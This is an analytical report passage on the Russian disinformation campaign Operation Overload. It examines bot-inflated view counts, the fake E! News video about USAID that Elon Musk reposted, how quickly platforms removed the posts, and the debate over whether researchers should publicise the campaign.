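Recorded Future (2024) thought that the operators had both aims, which are compatible. The 250 articles that CheckFirst found could count as lost time or as free publicity. Many of the claims are extreme, which fits publicity somewhat better, since a fact-checker can dismiss an absurd story fairly quickly but readers may still click on it. Maristany de las Casas suggests another audience, the people who pay for the campaign, because headlines would show them that it still matters.

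If the operators want publicity, researchers who expose the campaign may be helping them. In July 2025 ISD recommended reporting on it only when posts gained notable engagement from real users, the operators changed tactics, or large datasets revealed patterns that could help people detect the content. CheckFirst advised journalists not to cover isolated fakes without explaining the wider campaign. Neither rule is easy to apply close to an election, when a warning might help voters. Euronews, whose logo the operators have often stolen, published *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) five days before the Spanish vote.

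## How far the fakes reached, and whether that measures their harm

Most of what researchers know about Operation Overload's reach comes from the counters on its posts. X counts a view each time it displays a post, whether or not anyone watches the video. Engagement, meaning likes, shares and replies, requires deliberate action, but bots can produce it too. Only organic engagement, which comes from real users outside the campaign, is good evidence of an audience. It still doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since people may share a video because they already agree with it or to mock it.

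In early 2025 the campaign's posts had many views and almost no organic engagement. One video was a spectacular exception.

### What 2.5 million views consisted of

In its February 2025 dispatch on the German election, ISD reported that the network's 48 accounts had collected 2.5 million views in three months. Their posts also had 10,597 shares, all of which ISD traced to the amplifier network. The amplifiers were recognisable by their timing, since real readers would have come across a post at different times. One post, which falsely claimed that someone had planted explosives near German polling stations, received all 202 of its reposts at 6:33 pm on 27 January, six minutes after it went up.

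ISD gives an average of 52,488 views per post. This is about 2.5 million divided by the 48 accounts, so the average is correct only if each account counts as one post, which is probably what happened. ISD also gives averages of 23,689 views for November and December and 65,578 for January. These combine to exactly 52,488 if there were 15 posts in the first two months and 33 in January, and ISD counted 33 videos for January.

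An average of more than 50,000 views is hard to explain without artificial help, because accounts that post only once have had no chance to build a following. Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), a report on Russian operations before the same election, describes the campaign's accounts as having no sustained audience and depending on bots. ISD also thought the near-tripling of average views in January was mainly artificial.

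The operators may have bought much of this help. In its first-quarter analysis, ISD noted that the same apparent bot network also promoted cryptocurrency and pro-China posts, which suggests that it had other customers. ISD also cited VIGINUM's finding that the campaign seemed to buy X accounts from a company called WebMasterMarket.

The clearest examples of views that don't reflect a real audience come from 2026. During the campaign against Germany's state and local elections, Maristany de las Casas found a post with 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. The account had two followers and no other posts. Another post had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later.

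The same thing happened before Sweden's 2026 election. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova examined videos that the operators posted that August. Individual posts had between 133,000 and 211,000 views but only 263 to 397 reposts. Nazari and Smirnova thought inauthentic accounts had probably produced a substantial share of the apparent reach. They describe the amplifiers as generating views as well as likes and reposts.

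On TikTok, one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views, which suggests that many of the likes were fake. ISD detected no bots on Bluesky in the second quarter of 2025, and the campaign's posts there averaged less than one like each. That average may partly reflect how quickly Bluesky removed posts, but it is probably closer to what the videos could attract without artificial engagement.

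None of these studies separates real views from fake ones. In February, ISD acknowledged that the content had probably reached some real users. It suggested that they ignored it because they recognised it as false, because X limited its visibility, or because it was poor, with many posts "unconvincing, bizarre or confusing".

### The video that Elon Musk shared

On 5 February 2025 a fake video report with the logo of E! News, an American entertainment channel, began to spread on X. Travis's *Fact Check* for Lead Stories (2025) describes the 36-second video, in which a woman with a British accent says that USAID paid five actors to visit Ukraine and make Zelensky more popular, especially with Americans. The alleged payments total $38.5 million, from $20 million for Angelina Jolie to $1.5 million for Jean-Claude Van Damme.

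The timing suited the operators. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID, and Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort, had called the agency "a criminal organization" a few days earlier, according to The New York Times' *Falsehoods Fuel the Right-Wing Crusade Against U.S.A.I.D* (2025).

Reports differ on where the video first appeared. The New York Times reports that it first surfaced on an X account known for spreading Russian disinformation, and articles then appeared on the Russian sites Tsargrad and Pravda. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine linked to Russian disinformation*, says the claim appeared on those sites and in Russian Telegram channels before it spread on social media. Atkinson's order fits the route from Telegram to X that VIGINUM documented in 2024, but neither article gives times that would show which order is right.

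Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told Oremus and Jiménez of the Washington Post that the fake E! News video about USAID was seeded first with pro-Russian influencers who have real followers. An anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers then posted it on 5 February. Musk, who had 220 million followers, reposted it within hours, and then Donald Trump Jr. shared it. Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025) reported that the post had more than 3.8 million views on 6 February. ISD later gave a total of over 4.2 million, so about nine-tenths of the views came within roughly a day.

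That one post received more views than all 48 accounts in ISD's February dispatch had together in three months. The total also leaves out copies on other platforms. Atkinson found the claim on Facebook and Instagram, and The New York Times found the video on TikTok and Truth Social, where commenters called for USAID's elimination.

Ben Stiller quickly denied the claim, writing on X on 5 February that he had paid for his own trip, and E! News disowned the video the next day. Ahmed (2025), in *No, USAID didn’t pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine*, quotes a similar denial from Sean Penn's lawyer and notes that official rules capped reimbursement for lodging, meals and other expenses in Kyiv at $319 a day.

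X users wrote and approved a correction, called a Community Note, saying there was no evidence that E! News had published the report. According to The Insider's *Elon Musk shares fake video created by Russian disinfo network*, Musk took down his post only well after the note appeared. The video was still on X in May.

Researchers at Clemson and Recorded Future attributed the video to Operation Overload. The BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* reported only that the video had the hallmarks of a Russian operation the BBC had investigated before.

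AI's role is less certain. According to Incident 1061, the AI Incident Database's *Reportedly Viral USAID Disinformation Video Linked to Russian-Aligned Campaign Known as Matryoshka*, the campaign was suspected of using AI-generated narration and editing, but nobody had independently confirmed it. The campaign's most successful video needed no voice clone, because its narrator did not imitate a known person. The entry also lists Politico, the BBC and New York University as harmed parties, although the video mentions none of them. The database seems to have taken these names from The New York Times' article, where they appear because of other false claims about USAID.

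### How much of that reach the campaign earned

The operators' decisions helped the video spread. They chose a subject that was already in the news and made a claim that was false but not absurd. In an interview with May (2025) for *Russia tried to influence Germany’s election. Which country is the next target?*, Brian Liston, an analyst at Recorded Future, said they also changed their method, relying on particular influencers for this video instead of inauthentic accounts.

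However, most people saw the video through high-profile accounts that ISD describes as unrelated to the campaign. Linvill thought it "probably inevitable" that a Russian fake would eventually appeal to Musk, given how much time Musk spends on X, which would mean the operators needed persistence and luck more than skill.

The E! News video probably did not create the hostility to USAID. Musk was already attacking the agency, and other false claims about it spread at least as widely. The New York Times traces one of them to an X account that suggested Politico had received more than $8 million from USAID. The real figure was about $44,000, for subscriptions. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, echoed the claim in a post with more than 26 million views, and the White House announced that it would cancel its Politico subscriptions. The newspaper does not link that claim to a Russian fake.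 The video gave people who already disliked USAID another reason to be angry, but it would be hard to show that it affected what happened to the agency.

Liston mentioned an earlier success by the makers of such campaigns, a 2024 video, featured by an Indian newspaper, which claimed that the United Arab Emirates had suspended a purchase of French jets. In both cases the fake reached a large audience when a person or outlet that already had one passed it on.

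### How quickly platforms removed the posts

X had removed only about 20% of the first-quarter posts that ISD recorded, compared with 73% of the second-quarter posts. Bluesky and TikTok had each removed more than 90% of the second-quarter posts. ISD thought the platforms might be investigating more actively, or that the campaign had become predictable enough to trigger automated moderation. These rates cover only posts that ISD recorded, so the true rates were probably higher in both quarters.

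A post that X deletes after a week may already have received almost all the views it would ever get. The amplifiers usually boost a post within minutes, and the USAID video reached most of its audience in about a day. Removal is still useful, because an influencer might find any post left online.

Complaints from 2026 suggest that X remained slow. Nazari and Smirnova's organisations reported the Swedish videos as illegal impersonation on 22 August, four days after they appeared, through the tool that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The next day X declined to remove them, saying the content was not subject to removal under Swedish grounds for "scams and fraud", but it removed them a day later. Nazari and Smirnova say the operation had already peaked by then.

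Eric Stehr, a candidate for the Left party in Saxony-Anhalt, told DW that X had refused to remove one of the fake videos about him because it "saw no reason to take it down". Nazari and Smirnova also found that X seemed to restrict some of the accounts that amplified the posts, but often left the accounts that first published them. By contrast, they think Bluesky generally removes the material before many people see it. The operators did use hijacked accounts on Bluesky in April 2026, but the comparison suggests that X could act faster. No 2026 figure shows whether X's overall removal rate has fallen since the second quarter of 2025.

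### Does little engagement mean little harm?

The campaign drew little organic engagement, so it may have had little effect on public opinion. Concluding that it did little harm overall depends on several assumptions, some sounder than others.

The claim that organic engagement was low is well supported for the posts on X that ISD studied, apart from the USAID video. ISD, DW, Recorded Future, and Nazari and Smirnova all found the same pattern in different samples. The claim is less certain for Telegram, which ISD left out, and does not apply to emails, which have no public engagement counts.

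Many people may still have seen the posts, since plenty of people look at posts without liking or sharing them. If one in twenty of the 2.5 million views reported in ISD's February dispatch came from a person, X would have shown the posts to people 125,000 times. Nobody knows what share of the views came from people, but the sudden jumps in views suggest that it was small.

The next assumption, that posts with a small audience change few minds, is plausible. Recorded Future judged that Russian operations had "very likely not meaningfully altered voter behavior" before the 2025 German election, but it based that judgement largely on low engagement, so the judgement is not separate evidence for the assumption. When May suggested to Liston that limited evidence of impact does not mean minimal impact, Liston explained that the assessment rested on the platforms' own metrics.

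Election results are a poor measure of the fakes' harm. DW (2026) reported that the AfD won a decisive lead in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, after months of fakes about its rivals. But the party might have done just as well without the fakes, and none of the reports on the campaign compares people who saw them with people who did not.

A fake can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. It can hurt the person it impersonates or accuses even if only a few hundred people see it, and fact-checkers may spend time on a video that nobody else watches. Stehr planned to file a criminal complaint, although most of the views on videos like those about him may have come from bots. Low engagement is reasonable evidence that the campaign persuaded few people, but it is a very poor measure of these other harms.

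ISD has given differing assessments of the campaign's success. In May 2025 Joseph Bodnar, a senior research manager at ISD, told Oremus and Jiménez that the campaign would achieve its goal if just one video in 100 caught on. One success in 135 is close to that rate. In July, however, ISD concluded that the campaign appeared to have failed at the basic tasks of engaging real users and avoiding detection, and was "delivering limited geopolitical value".

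The difference is partly because the second quarter had no equivalent of the USAID video. Both statements also depend on what ISD did not measure. Whether one success in 135 is worthwhile depends on the resources spent on the other 134 and on what the success achieved. ISD refers to a growing gap between the resources invested in the operation and its return, but does not estimate those resources. The success rate is also uncertain, because one viral post is too little evidence to predict the next, and the campaign's full output was larger than ISD's sample.

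The operators may measure success differently. Liston said that the Social Design Agency, which some researchers link to Operation Overload, is required by its contracts to show the Russian government that its work attracts attention. Under such a contract, a fake view could be useful even if it persuades nobody, as long as the client does not check whether it is real. Lyndell found that the agency's staff kept a folder for the Presidential Administration on the related Doppelgänger operation, which included both reposts of a false story about Zelensky buying yachts and efforts to debunk it. Operation Overload may well report its results in a similar way, but no such folder for it is public.

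### Whether researchers should publicise the campaign

In July 2025, ISD advised people to limit their reporting on the campaign. It argued that regular coverage of operations with little reach can make them look more influential, show their content to new audiences and reduce trust in information generally. It preferred "disruption over exposure", with platforms removing the posts while researchers continued to monitor them.

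There is also a good case for exposing the fakes publicly. Platforms often act only after researchers point them out, and people who know how the fakes work may be less likely to believe them. Recorded Future thought that persistent tracking and exposure had helped to limit the effects of Russian operations. It recommended explaining their tactics without overstating their impact, and advised the public not to engage with the posts. Meyer notes that Germany's domestic intelligence service also warned publicly about the campaign in 2026.

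By September 2026 ISD's position had become less settled. Maristany de las Casas described a choice between exposing the campaign when its content starts to gain traction and publicising its weaknesses in advance. Publicising them early could serve as a "show of strength", but might also spread the false claims. The report is closer to this second option, since it describes 269 posts with apparently little organic engagement and, in the words of its title, no new tricks. It is still compatible with the July advice, which made an exception for large datasets that help people detect the campaign.

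The USAID video shows the problem with waiting for a fake to gain traction before publicizing it. By the time a researcher had confirmed that the video was spreading, it had probably reached most of the people who would ever see it. Early publicity does not always stop the spread either. CheckFirst and VIGINUM had both exposed the campaign in June 2024, eight months before Musk reposted its video.

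Nazari and Smirnova seem to have handled the Swedish videos with a sensible compromise. They alerted X, the authorities, the targeted parties and the impersonated media, and warned Swedish civil society organisations not to spend time fact-checking individual claims. They also published an account of how the campaign works and urged journalists not to reproduce its claims and images unnecessarily. No study of the campaign has tested whether this approach does more good than saying nothing, but it gives the operators fewer headlines than debunking each video separately would.
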